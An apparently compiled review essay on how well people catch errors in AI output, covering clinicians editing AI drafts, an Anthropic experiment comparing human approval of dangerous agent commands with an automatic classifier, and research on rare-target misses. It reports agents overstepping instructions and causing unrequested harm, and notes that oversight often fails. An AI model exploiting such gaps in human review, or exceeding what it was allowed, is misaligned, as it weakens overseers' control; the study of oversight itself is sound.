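A doctor who reviews an AI-drafted message or note can't run a test on it. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients for errors that occurred naturally rather than being planted. An AI checker, not a person, looked for the errors. It found an average of 0.27 per draft in the 132 drafts that clinicians used and 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded.

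Clinicians therefore seem to have filtered out some bad drafts, particularly those with obvious faults such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. A few subtler errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used. But the largest of these differences was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts. Clinicians also discard drafts for reasons unrelated to errors, so these figures can't be converted into a catch rate.

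*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* is one of two hospital studies that followed AI drafts through editing. One of its 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced doctor left it in. Six drafts left something out, but the doctors omitted the same item in 21 of the 36 notes they wrote by hand on the same cases. Without that comparison, a researcher could easily have blamed the AI for omissions that doctors often make too.

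*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* compared AI-drafted and physician-drafted summaries after junior doctors had edited them. Senior doctors judged the overall quality to be equal but found slightly more false statements in the edited AI drafts. The junior doctors had made over 20% fewer edits to the AI drafts, which may be why more of the errors remained.

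Experiments with planted errors show larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
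|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists were much more accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but experience made little difference when it was right. This is stronger evidence that skill helps than the trend in the coding study, although even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

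Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions contained planted errors for one group and none for the other. The group with the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. But the gap between the groups reflects both the harm from wrong suggestions and the help the other group got from correct ones.

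A citation can reassure a doctor much as a passed test reassures a programmer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician's own answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the physician resisted the wrong answer 92% of the time if no cited source supported it, but only 35% of the time if one did. However, the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer. Those already persuaded by the AI may have been more willing to see support, so the citation may not have caused the whole drop.

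People also miss many errors in finished work when no AI is involved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a trial in which 522 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, or 29%, and short training courses improved this only modestly. A low catch rate for an agent's work therefore doesn't show that people check it less carefully than a colleague's. To test that, experimenters would have to give reviewers the same faulty work and tell only some of them that an AI had produced it.

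## One dangerous command among many permission prompts

Someone supervising a coding agent may answer dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon, nearly all for harmless commands, whereas a peer reviewer judges a single paper. Before Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code, it tested whether people notice the occasional dangerous command. It published the results in August 2026.

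The company used a research vendor to have 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that could not run, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic tested its classifier, the AI model behind the automatic check, on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89%), at the same rate in short and long sessions.

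### Did testers stop paying attention?

In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's engineers had already offered an explanation for such a fall. They wrote that people pay less attention to each approval the more approvals they see, and that this "approval fatigue" appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. Psychologists call the underlying process habituation, in which a response weakens as the same harmless stimulus recurs.

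Habituation would produce this pattern, but so would differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click "approve" without reading get through prompts quickly, so those who had answered 50 prompts before the swap may have been careless from the start.

For example, suppose careful testers always refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always refuse 5%. If 80% of the people tested early are careful and everyone tested after 50 prompts is hasty, the refusal rate will fall from 17% to 5%, even though nobody's attention has changed.

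Choosing the moment of the swap at random would help rule this out, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. If the swap came after a fixed time, hasty testers would have answered more prompts by then. Even making the swap at a randomly chosen prompt number would not be enough if some sessions ended early, because only long sessions could include a late swap. A fair test would use only sessions that run past 50 prompts and randomly assign each one an early or a late swap.

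Testers also get tired during a session and may hurry to finish. They may realize that nothing in the test environment matters. After 50 harmless prompts, they have good reason to expect another harmless one, and the rarity of dangerous commands can lower catch rates even in short sessions.

The classifier's steady block rate suggests that the late commands were no harder to recognise than the earlier ones. Testers did worse on the commands that the classifier missed, so some of the same commands seem to have been difficult for both. If the late commands had been harder, the classifier would probably have missed more of them.

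### How much the fall explains

Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in the late group. But if the refusal rate never rose above 17%, the overall average of 13.6% means that at most about three in ten testers had answered 50 prompts. The 5% figure is therefore based on roughly 15 refusals at most. If the late group had 300 people, the 95% confidence interval would be 3% to 8%. If it had 60, the interval would be 2% to 14%, and the fall in the refusal rate would be much less certain.

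Even if habituation during the session caused the whole fall, it would account for few of the misses. If all 1,053 testers had refused the dangerous command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have refused it instead of 143, and 874 would have approved it instead of 910. Most testers missed the command even when it came early, so shorter sessions alone would not have made them reliable. Some may have already formed a habit of approving prompts in their own work, but the experiment can't show that.

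It is also unclear whether testers stopped recognising danger or became more reluctant to refuse. To tell which, we would need to know how often they refused harmless commands, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they wrongly refused 2.5% of harmless commands early on, for example, their sensitivity (d′) would have been 1.0 at that stage.

| Harmless commands refused after 50 prompts | Late sensitivity | What would have changed |
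|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.0 | Testers were as able to recognise danger but refused less readily |
| 2.5% | 0.3 | Testers were much less able to recognise danger |

Every tester answered ordinary prompts as well, so anyone with a log of those answers could calculate the real figures.

### Other evidence of declining attention

In the browser game about approving an agent's commands, players missed fewer threats after the first couple of commands, then more towards the end, according to scalex.dev. When scalex.dev grouped players by how many commands they completed, the late rise appeared in every group. So mixing players with short and long sessions can't explain the rise, though it might in Anthropic's experiment.

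But the timing of the rise also fits habituation poorly. If the number of prompts caused the rise, it should have begun after about the same number of commands in every group. Instead, it came near the end of the game whether players had completed few commands or many. The author suggests that players may have rushed as the clock ran out, which fits that timing better. The games were also too short to show much about what happens after 50 prompts.

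*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests, and together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. The researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
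|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Meanwhile, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

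Yu and colleagues consider habituation under a growing workload the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as thoroughly, but fewer comments could reflect fewer faults rather than less careful inspection. The longer wait isn't clear evidence of habituation either, because it includes time when nobody was looking at the code. The study shows that the same reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more errors.

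In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of developers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something, which is time pressure rather than habituation.

People who approve prompts without close review may still check their agents' code carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review. Overall, 64% often did so for at least one kind, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a tester who approved the dangerous command could still have checked the agent's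 code thoroughly.

### Would fewer prompts help?

If too many prompts wear people out, removing the harmless ones should improve their judgement of the rest. Yan's experiment with a simulated day of agent actions tested this on a small scale. One group was asked about all 18 actions. Another was asked about only ten, including all seven that went beyond the user's request, because an AI model had let the other eight through.

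| | All 18 actions | Ten selected actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 |
| Overreaching actions approved | 40% | 46% |
| Average time per prompt | 7.9 seconds | 12.0 seconds |

People with fewer prompts spent longer on each one but did not block more of the overreaching actions. They blocked slightly fewer, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They may also have taken longer because the model had removed actions that were probably quick to judge.

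Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, so this result doesn't rule out that fewer prompts would help someone who would otherwise answer hundreds. It does suggest that people can approve actions they didn't ask for even when they have time to read the prompt. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to a sandbox, a restricted area where it could work freely, the number of prompts fell by 84%. The company did not report whether users judged the remaining prompts any better.

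Many people deal with the burden by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. For example, a prompt might name a setup script without showing the code inside, so reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal what the script does.

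According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks bypassed. Its experiment could not measure this response to fatigue, because the dangerous command always appeared in a prompt. Users in a bypassed session see no prompt to refuse, so they catch no dangerous commands at this stage.

### What human review added to the classifier

Anthropic reported how many commands the testers and the classifier each blocked, and how often only one of them did. The remaining numbers can be worked out by subtraction.

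| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the human reviewer and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone and 13.6% for human review alone.

Testers were less likely to catch the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They refused only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, not six. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.005) if the cases were independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If many testers saw the same few commands, a single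 weakness in the classifier could account for many of its 116 misses, which would make the comparison less certain.

If one command in 1,000 were dangerous and people performed as they did here, they would have to review about 175,000 commands to catch one dangerous command that the classifier had missed.

This calculation applies to people who check every command. They might do better if they saw only a few suspicious commands, each with an explanation of the concern. Claude Code narrows the task in a similar way, since it returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. But selection alone may not be enough. Seven of the ten prompts in Yan's filtered group were for overreaching actions, and people still approved nearly half of those.

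### Was it a fair comparison?

The planted commands may have been easier for the classifier to catch than real ones. The classifier checks for signs that the user has authorised an action. An earlier version missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up" work could be mistaken for permission to overwrite its history. A dangerous command swapped into an unrelated task is less likely to come with such a misleading request. Still, the experiment's 89% catch rate is compatible with the earlier result, because with only 52 cases the confidence interval for that version's catch rate is about 70% to 91%.

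Testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have lowered their catch rate. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command may have noticed it and reasonably assumed it could do no harm. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone asked testers afterwards if they had seen the danger.

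The comparison also has no figure for how often people blocked harmless commands, so it can't show how they and the classifier compare on those. The earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees. That rate is far too low for the classifier to have caught 89% of dangerous commands by blocking everything, so a high false-alarm rate is unlikely to explain its large lead.

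Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment in the announcement that the classifier was becoming its default. Its account is a few short paragraphs that don't list the commands and give little detail about the participants. Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text but paid developers in the chart caption. The difference matters if some of them could not understand the commands.

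The company gave several reasons for the change besides the experiment. With prompts, developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in the middle of other work, and the interruptions prevent an agent from working for long on its own. At business customers that adopted the automatic check, the people who used it completed about 25% more pull requests.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting of an experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. An AI model also graded the harm. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

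The software developer Simon Willison responded the day after the announcement. He agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, particularly that the automatic check resists malicious instructions hidden in content the agent reads. The game's author welcomed the new default too, and thought the experiment confirmed that constant prompts cause fatigue. The experiment is stronger evidence that people miss dangerous commands than that they miss them because of fatigue.

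Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists the automatic check as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment did not test that kind of review, in which people know which actions matter and have something to lose if they approve the wrong one.

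## Why rare errors are missed more often

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session, which fatigue can't explain. The rarity of dangerous commands might explain it, because nearly every permission prompt a developer sees is for a harmless one. In many experiments, psychologists have found that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, even when those things are no harder to see.

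### Searching for rare targets

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for targets in crowded displays somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. This increase in misses is called the low-prevalence effect.

The researchers also mixed targets of different frequencies in one experiment. People missed 11% of the targets that appeared in 44% of displays, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. Frequently finding other targets didn't help them find the rarest kind. Similarly, a reviewer who often rejects clumsy plans may be no better prepared to catch a rare command that sends data out.

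Mitroff and Biggs (2013) studied much rarer targets in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, using millions of trials from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. According to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

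Frequency probably accounts for most of the gap in detection between common and rare items. Detection rose steadily with the logarithm of an item's frequency, and this curve fitted the data closely (adjusted R² = 0.92). However, the rare items were different objects from the common ones, so difficulty could also explain the gap if rarer items were consistently harder to recognise.

Mitroff told APS that cancer may be present in about 1% of mammograms, while any particular sign of it is far rarer. Similarly, if 1% of an agent's actions were faulty, each type of error, such as a wrong date, a leaked password or a needless deletion, would make up only part of that 1%.

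### A stricter criterion

People could miss rare targets more often because they become worse at telling targets from other things (a lower d′) or because they require more evidence before reporting one (a higher c). To find out which, Caruso, Fox and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). Each comparison was between a condition with targets in 1–30% of displays and one with targets in 40–60%.

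When targets were rare, the criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity hardly differed (0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). The average shift may be somewhat too large, because smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Still, the researchers expect nearly all future studies to find a shift in the same direction.

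In *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022), for example, sixteen drivers watched dashboard camera clips, each a third of a second long, and reported whether they had seen a hazard such as a pedestrian in the road.

| | Hazards in 50% of clips | Hazards in 4% of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards missed | 18.2% | 39.7% |
| False alarms | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.31 | 2.53 |
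| Criterion (c) | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The drivers missed more than twice as many hazards when hazards were rare, although their sensitivity (their ability to tell hazards from non-hazards) had, if anything, increased. In a later experiment, 32 people missed 37% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of clips and 57% when they appeared in 1%. However, each person saw only five hazards at the 1% rate.

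Adding reviewers also helps less when the rarity of errors makes all of them less willing to report one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more, because voting corrects mistakes only when most voters get the item right.

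Letting any one reviewer block an agent's action would work better than a vote. Two reviewers who each catch 49% of faulty actions would together catch 74% if their mistakes were independent. But they would also block more sound actions, and reviewers who see the same work and share the same expectations will often miss the same faults.

### Giving up the search sooner

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner initially proposed a different explanation, that after many displays without a target, people stop searching earlier and so sometimes give up before reaching the target. Response times in Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, fit this explanation. In that experiment, 106 people looked for a letter T among Ls and learned after each display whether they had been right. They spent less time on displays without a T when 20% of displays contained one than when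 80% did.

Early stopping is hard to tell apart from a strict criterion because both increase misses and reduce false alarms. People with a strict criterion demand more evidence before they report a target. Someone who stops after looking at half the objects will find fewer targets, but will also have fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for one.

The road clips help separate the two explanations. Each clip lasted a third of a second, so the drivers couldn't save time by looking at less of it, but the effect still appeared. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* also argues against early stopping as the cause when people search displays that keep changing. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down but still missed many of the rare targets.

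The effect can therefore occur without early stopping, though early stopping may well add to it when people can choose how long to look, as reviewers of agents usually can. Someone who has opened the screenshots behind 40 bookings and found the right date every time has some reason to skip checking the 41st.

### Hasty answers and second chances

A person may also see the target and press the wrong key. After hundreds of displays without a target, the "nothing here" response becomes a habit, and the person may press that key before they have finished thinking. Fleck and Mitroff tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) by letting people take back their last answer.

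Twenty people searched for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food. Half of them could reverse their previous answer by pressing a key during the next display.

| Displays with a tool | Missed without the correction key | Missed with it, before corrections | Missed with it, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

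The correction key removed most of the misses at 2%, and 94% of all corrections were of missed tools. People without the key also seemed to notice some of their mistakes. They answered 231 milliseconds faster before a miss than before a hit, and slowed by 161 milliseconds after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

Fleck and Mitroff's results support the claim that the correction key made the effect of prevalence much smaller. They went further and concluded that prevalence doesn't affect the error rate when people can correct themselves. But even after corrections, misses rose from 4% to 10%, and an experiment with ten people per group could easily fail to detect a real difference of that size.

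Later experiments found that letting people correct their answers wasn't enough to prevent these misses. In a search of simulated luggage by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), people who could correct themselves still frequently missed some types of rare target. Kosovicheva and colleagues asked drivers after every clip whether they wanted to change their answer. The drivers missed 34% of hazards when hazards were rare and 18% when they were common, close to the results without correction. A habit of answering "no" is also a poor explanation for the experiment with mixed targets, because people in it often had to answer "yes".

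Slips probably matter most when the target is obvious once seen, like a hammer among toys. A reviewer who clicks "approve" and immediately realises that the command deletes a database has made such a slip. A delay of a few seconds before the command runs would give them time to cancel it, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who never saw what the command would do.

### How people learn that errors are rare

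People can adjust to rarity only if they know about it. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift in criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. When Kosovicheva and colleagues removed this feedback, the low-prevalence effect nearly vanished: people missed 27% of rare hazards and 24% of common ones. Cox repeated the search for the letter T with 98 people, also without feedback, and found no reliable effect on misses, but people raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

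This reversal has appeared in simpler tasks too. When people sort coloured patches into blue and purple, they call more of the borderline patches blue as blue ones become scarce. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, attributed the contradiction between such results and the low-prevalence effect to whether people receive feedback. Someone who keeps answering "purple" without learning whether they are right may begin to suspect that they are missing some blues.

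People can also learn that targets are rare without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback but told people before each set of displays how common tools would be, and people without the correction key missed 31% of the tools when tools were rare. The students who classified blood cells also got no feedback in the main part of the experiment, but they knew the proportion of cancerous cells.

Epping and colleagues then showed that people's expectations affect how much they miss, even when the true prevalence stays the same. On a medical labelling app, 20% of the unlabelled pictures showed cancerous cells. The app also included pictures with known answers and gave people feedback on those. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled pictures when half of the feedback pictures showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

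Most reviewers of agents work between these conditions. Nobody tells them after each approval whether it was correct, but they get some feedback from seeing whether anything breaks. This feedback is biased because silent defects cause no visible failure, so reviewers may come to believe that errors are even rarer than they are. A visible failure may have the opposite effect for a while, as it seemed to in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding study.

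### Looking for the most suspicious item

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes a remedy that needs no training. The researchers asked people to pick the object that looked most like the target, even if no target was present, instead of asking whether there was one. With normal instructions, people missed many more of the rare targets. With this "similarity search", the researchers found no low-prevalence effect in any of three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 people.

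The new question makes rarity irrelevant to the answer, since every display has a most similar object. It also prevents people from stopping with a quick "no". But *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* (Gillies and Kosovicheva, 2025) points out that real searches often need a yes-or-no decision. After picking the most suspicious object in a bag, a screener still has to decide whether to open the bag, and rarity can affect that decision as much as before.

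An equivalent for agents would be to have reviewers point out the riskiest step in every plan. Ghosh and colleagues' what-if prompt similarly asked people to name the most critical step, and it did not reduce overreliance. But their study barely tests similarity search, because three in five of the plans were flawed, so there was no rarity effect to remove.

### The best criterion when errors are rare

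A stricter criterion for rare errors can be reasonable, because a reviewer trying to minimize the total harm from mistakes would also adopt one. Kosovicheva and colleagues credit this idea to Green and Swets's 1966 book on signal detection, and it follows from the bell-curve model.

Measure a reviewer's suspicion of an item, x, from the midpoint between the two averages, so that sound items average −d′/2 and faulty ones d′/2. A given level of suspicion is then e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. If a share p of all items is faulty, the odds that this particular item is faulty are

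[p / (1 − p)] × e^(d′x)

Rejecting the item is worthwhile if these odds, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. The best criterion is the level of suspicion at which the two sides are equal:

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

The catch rate, the share of faulty items that arouse more suspicion than c, is Φ(d′/2 − c). The false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c). Φ, the inverse of z, turns a position on the bell curve back into a percentage.

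Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, and missing a faulty action is as bad as rejecting a sound one. If 10% of actions are faulty, the best decision criterion is c = ln(9)/2 = 1.10, and the catch rate is Φ(1 − 1.10), or about 46%.

| Prevalence | Best criterion (c) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Mistakes per 1,000 items | Mistakes if the reviewer approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
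| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 1.0 | 1 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row, but the catch rate falls from 84% to 10% when 1% of items are faulty, and to less than 1% when 0.1% are. A reviewer who kept the neutral criterion at a prevalence of 1% would catch 84% of the errors but make 159 mistakes per 1,000 items, nearly all false alarms. Judged by total mistakes, careful review of rare errors is hardly better than approving everything.

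That bleak result comes from assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful. Wrongly approving the deletion of a database does far more harm than wrongly refusing to clear some old files. If a miss were 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion at a prevalence of 1% would be zero again, and the reviewer would catch 84% of the errors.

The drivers' criterion became stricter between the two conditions, but only by roughly 60% of the increase that the equal-cost formula gives. With their sensitivity of 2.53 and hazards in 4% of clips, the best criterion under that formula was 1.26, at which they would have missed about half the hazards. Their actual criterion was 0.99, and they missed 40%.

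The formula also leaves out the time a reviewer needs to read a trace and become suspicious. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines when checking is worth that time. In one of its experiments, an AI model reviewed AI-written drafts about companies' financial statements after being told how often such drafts contained errors. The instructions put the loss from an undetected error at 10 hours and the time to look up one line at three minutes. With these figures, checking every line saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

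In nearly every review, the model checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even point. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people, but the same calculation applies to any reviewer. Suppose a full check of an agent's report takes five minutes, always finds the error if there is one, and saves 10 hours when it does. Checking then saves time on average only if more than about one report in 120 is wrong. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who cares only about total time would not check the reports at all.

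### How common errors are in the agent experiments

None of the main experiments with agents had errors anywhere near that rare.

| Experiment | What people judged | Share that was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Plans and drafts | 3 of 5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | Finished answers | 2 of 3 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished answers | 1 of 2 |
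| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code for small tasks | 2 of 3, half of them silent defects |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Assertions | About half |
| Yan, all actions shown | Agent actions | 7 of 18 |
| scalex.dev | Commands in a game | About 34% |
| *EduPanel* | Ratings of teaching videos | About 25% |
| Anthropic | Permission prompts | One per session |

In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command made up about 2% or less of the prompts for anyone who had already answered 50. The experiment's catch rate was 13.6%, compared with about 40% to 70% in the other experiments that reported one.

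The low-prevalence effect would produce such a gap, but so could other differences between the experiments, such as whether people knew to expect errors. Among the experiments with common errors, the catch rate doesn't rise with prevalence. A quarter of the ratings in *EduPanel* were wrong, while a third of the programs in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had silent defects, yet the *EduPanel* reviewers caught a larger share of the errors.

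In Yan's experiment, removing eight harmless actions raised the share of overreaching ones from 39% to 70%. People did not catch more of the overreaching actions, but with so few prompts they had little opportunity to learn how common those actions were.

### One faulty action in a thousand

Suppose half the items in an experiment are faulty, and reviewers catch 84% of the faulty items and wrongly reject 16% of the sound ones. That corresponds to a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion. What share of the errors would the same people catch at work if one action in a thousand were faulty?

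If they kept the neutral criterion, they would catch 84% of faulty actions but also reject about 190 sound actions for every faulty one they stopped. Hardly anyone would put up with that for long. If they moved all the way to the criterion that would be best if misses and false alarms were equally bad, they would catch 0.7%, and if they moved 60% of the way, as the drivers did, they would catch about 14%. The laboratory result is compatible with all three figures because it doesn't show how far people's criterion will move.

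Reporting sensitivity (d′) as well as the catch rate only partly helps. Sensitivity barely changed with prevalence in the search experiments, so it may carry over to real work better than the catch rate does. But people may also look harder in an experiment than they would at work.

The search experiments can't fill the gap either, because most used prevalences of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%. Some real tasks have prevalences below 1%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers for every 1,000 women who have a screening mammogram. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifts roughly in proportion to the difference in prevalence, measured in percentage points. On that pattern, going from 1% to 0.1% would make almost no difference, but it makes a large difference under the formula and in the luggage game.

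The direct way to settle the question is to run the experiment at one error in a thousand, but collecting reviewers' responses to 50 errors would then require 50,000 decisions. Even then, if reviewers caught half of the errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be 37% to 63%.

The time needed depends on what people review. Yan's participants took about 10 seconds per prompt, so 50,000 prompts would take around 140 hours. If 50 people each answered 1,000 prompts containing one error, each would need nearly three hours. That is feasible, but the effect of rarity would be hard to separate from the effect of tiredness. At five minutes per finished answer, the time limit in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, 50,000 decisions would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

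Comparing two explanation formats would require even more decisions. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 52% to 65%, each format would need 220 judgements of faulty work, which would mean 220,000 decisions per format.

An experiment about rare errors has to give each person a long run of sound items, or recruit people who have already seen one in their everyday work. Recruiting more people and giving each of them only a few items doesn't work. Twenty people who see 50 items each make 1,000 decisions in total, but none of them sees enough items to learn from experience how rare the errors are.

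### Is reviewing an agent like searching a picture?

The results of the search experiments may not apply to reviewing an agent's plan. People searching for a hammer know what one looks like, while a reviewer has to understand the task, think of what could go wrong and sometimes notice that a step is missing. The experiments also pack hundreds of quick decisions into an hour or so.

Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 in a day, while airport screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag. They also cited a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately people who read medical images detected disease. Judged by review time, permission prompts are more like bags, and a plan or a finished report is more like an X-ray, so the evidence for a low-prevalence effect would be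 strongest for prompts.

But the effect doesn't depend on searching a crowded picture. The students who missed half of the cancerous cells were looking at one cell at a time, and the drivers glimpsed a road only once. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists studies that found the effect when people checked mammograms, skin lesions and luggage. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. All of these tasks are visual, though, and none involves following an argument or noticing a missing step.

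The formula for the best criterion applies to any judgment based on uncertain evidence, not just judgments about pictures. Someone who knows that errors are rare has reason to require more evidence before reporting one. People reviewing plans are therefore likely to use a stricter criterion too, but the formula can't show how much stricter.

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct test, because it varied how often an AI system was wrong while people checked its output. Participants had to decide whether an image contained a perfect T among similar letters. A simulated AI drew a box around any letter it identified as a T, but it could miss a T or box the wrong letter. The instructions warned that it would not always be right.

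The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95% but kept the target, a T, in 60% of the images, so the AI's errors became rarer without targets becoming rarer. Because the AI was simulated, they could also choose which images it got wrong, so the rarer errors didn't have to come from harder images.

People became less likely to notice the AI's errors when it was very accurate. They had more trouble with a T that the AI had missed than with a box around the wrong letter, because they could check the box at a glance but had to search the whole image for the T. Errors in an agent's plan differ in a similar way, since a reviewer can read a wrong step but not a missing one.

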